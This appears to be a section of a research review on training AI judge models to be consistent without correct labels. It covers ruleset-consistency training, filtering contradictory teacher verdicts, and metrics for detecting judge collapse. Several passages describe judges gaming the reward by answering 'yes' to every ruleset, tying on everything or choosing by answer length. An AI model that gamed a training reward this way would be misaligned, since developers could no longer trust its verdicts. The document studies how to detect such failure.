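In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues trained judges without correct labels. The judges decide whether a chatbot's response breaks any of 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". A judge can consider the whole ruleset in one call or each rule in a separate call. If it finds that a response breaks any rule, it should also find that the response breaks the ruleset. If it finds no violation but is unsure about at least one rule, it should be unsure about the ruleset.

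All six judges in the study often failed this test, almost always because they were more lenient when given all the rules together. In one case, a chatbot told a parent how much melatonin to give a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57. The mismatches became more common as the ruleset grew, and repeated calls showed that chance wasn't the main cause.

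A judge could remove every mismatch by answering "no" to everything, for single rules and for the ruleset. To prevent this, the researchers stored the original model's verdicts before training. They asked Gemma-4-31B about each rule twice for every training example, and used the answers to work out how likely each ruleset verdict was:

*reward for "yes" = 1 − product over all rules of the share of answers other than "yes"*

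*reward for "no" = product over all rules of the share of "no" answers*

"Unsure" earns whatever is left. If one rule got a "yes" and a "no", and every other rule got two "no" answers, then "yes" and "no" on the ruleset earn 0.5 each. If five rules are divided this way, "yes" earns 0.97. The judge also gets smaller bonuses for listing a verdict on every rule and for giving a ruleset verdict that follows from that list.

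Because the stored verdicts never change, the judge can't increase its reward by changing its answers about single rules. But training on rulesets could still shift those answers by accident, since the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. The judge's ruleset answers might then agree with the stored verdicts but contradict its current single-rule answers. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities on single-rule questions move away from the original model's. They switched off the usual penalty of this kind on ruleset questions, where they wanted the answers to change.

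On 500 new examples, inconsistency fell from 0.709 to 0.375. Training changed 36.4% of the ruleset verdicts but only 3.7% of the single-rule verdicts, so the judge had mostly moved in the intended direction. It also reasoned longer about the ruleset. The researchers counted its verdicts to check that it hadn't settled on one answer, and found that it still used all three.

### A constant verdict despite the anchor

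When Liao and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-8B in the same way, its inconsistency also fell substantially, but it then answered "yes" to almost every question about the ruleset. Training changed 81.6% of its ruleset verdicts. This is the closest case so far to a judge collapsing under a reward for agreeing with itself, and it happened despite a frozen anchor.

This probably happened because the anchor was itself almost constant. A single "yes" among the 57 rules makes the ruleset verdict "yes". Training changed 10.3% of Qwen's single-rule verdicts, or about six per example, but only 7.6% of the ruleset verdicts built from them. This suggests that most examples had several more violations than the one needed for a "yes". If the stored verdicts nearly always combine to "yes", a judge can earn nearly the full reward by answering "yes" whatever the input.

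The same strategy might even have been more consistent than the trained Gemma judge. The original Gemma disagreed with its single-rule verdicts on 70.9% of the examples, almost always by being too lenient. If the single-rule verdicts added up to "yes" in 90% of those cases, a judge that always answered "yes" would be inconsistent on at most 36.2% of the examples, slightly fewer than the trained judge's 37.5%. Gemma seems to have learned something better than always answering "yes", since it kept using all three verdicts, but the inconsistency rate couldn't have shown the difference.

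Training a judge to match an anchor also teaches it the anchor's mistakes. If the original model wrongly decides that a plain, accurate explanation of the seasons breaks the rule "Be creative", the trained judge learns to report a violation of the ruleset. This could happen fairly often, because many of the largest gaps between single-rule and ruleset verdicts were on rules about style. The more lenient ruleset verdict may sometimes be right, since the other rules can show that a response had good reason to be plain. Liao and colleagues say that training the single-rule verdicts to match the ruleset verdicts would be equally valid. Their experiment shows that a developer can choose the direction, but without correct labels it can't show which direction makes the judge more accurate.

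### Removing contradictory verdicts from the training data

A judge can also learn by imitating the verdicts of a stronger teacher model. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed contradictions from the teacher's verdicts before training. The teacher, Qwen2.5-Max, compared pairs of answers from 14 models in both orders. They treated a pair as tied if the two orders gave different winners.

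For each question, they looked for groups of answers in which a chain of wins and ties led from every answer to every other, so that no ranking could separate them. They ranked the answers in each group by number of wins, counting equal numbers as a tie. Then they deleted every verdict that didn't fit the ranking, about 20% of the data.

This filter needs no labels, so it can't detect a bad teacher that is consistent. It would keep every verdict from a teacher that always picked the longer answer or, if the prompt allowed ties, from one that always declared a tie. It would discard every verdict from a teacher that always picked the answer shown first, because that teacher always names a winner while the reconstructed ranking contains only ties.

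Yu and colleagues measured non-transitivity as the share of answers that belong to a tangled group, leaving out groups in which every pair is tied. The table shows averages for copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained on five sets of questions:

| Judge | Non-transitivity | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen2.5-Max | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Trained on all the teacher's verdicts | 64.3% | 66.5% |
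| Trained on the filtered verdicts | 50.5% | 67.1% |

Deleting 20% of the data at random had little effect, so the improvement in transitivity came from choosing which verdicts to delete. Non-transitivity fell by almost 14 points, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points. The teacher agreed with people more often than the judges trained on filtered data did, even though it was much less transitive.

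The judges could have become more transitive by tying more often. In the main experiment they couldn't declare ties, although verdicts that changed with the order still counted as ties. In a second experiment the prompt allowed ties, and Yu and colleagues report tie rates for one of the five sets of questions. The judge trained on filtered verdicts tied 6.1% of the time there, compared with 10.1% for the judge trained on all the verdicts, so the filter made the judge more decisive at least on those questions.

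The judge also looked worse on that set, where non-transitivity rose from 83.2% to 85.9% after filtering. On the other four sets, it fell by 3.6 to 6.3 points. Yu and colleagues attribute the rise to their measure leaving out all-tied groups, which favoured the judge that tied more.

### What to log during training

A developer can't tell from the reward alone whether a judge is learning or collapsing. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on majority votes, the reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. A few other measurements distinguish the ways a judge can fail. The last column assumes the developer has some pairs whose better answer is known and some responses known to break or follow the rules.

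| What the judge has learned | Verdicts or scores | Results on known cases |
|---|---|---|
| To tie on everything | only ties | no pair right |
| To pick the first slot | only "first" | no pair right in both orders |
| To give everything the same score | no spread | no better answer scored higher |
| To answer "yes" on every ruleset | only "yes" | every violation caught, no good response accepted |
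| To pick the longer answer | look normal | right only where the better answer is longer |

Verdict counts are easy to record, but interpreting them requires a baseline. A judge that answers "yes" 90% of the time may be doing well if "yes" is right for 90% of the responses, but it may be collapsing if "yes" is right for only 60%. In the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the stored verdicts would have been the useful baseline. If nearly all of them were "yes", the developer would have known before training that a constant verdict could earn almost the full reward.

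The tie rate is more informative if the log separates null pairs from signal pairs, because a judge moving toward constant ties will tie more often on both kinds of pair. For a pointwise judge, the log should record the variance between answers as well as the variance between repeats.

When a judge supplies the reward for training another model, it also matters how often the judge gives several answers to the same question the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measured this for judges that returned "true" or "false" and for judges that returned a score from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 scores produced fewer ties in all eight settings, but the models trained on them did better in only 10 of 16 comparisons.

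A few dozen pairs whose better answer is known are enough to reveal a collapse into ties, because accuracy falls to zero. Smaller declines take more pairs to detect. With 100 pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so a drop to 77% could easily be chance. The judge should see each pair in both orders. The better answer should be the shorter one about half the time, or a judge that chooses by length will pass.

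These pairs should be held out of the training data and used to help choose which version of the judge to keep. Liao and colleagues saved a copy of each model every 100 steps and kept the one with the lowest inconsistency on 300 separate examples. That rule would select a copy that always answered "yes" if that copy had the lowest inconsistency.
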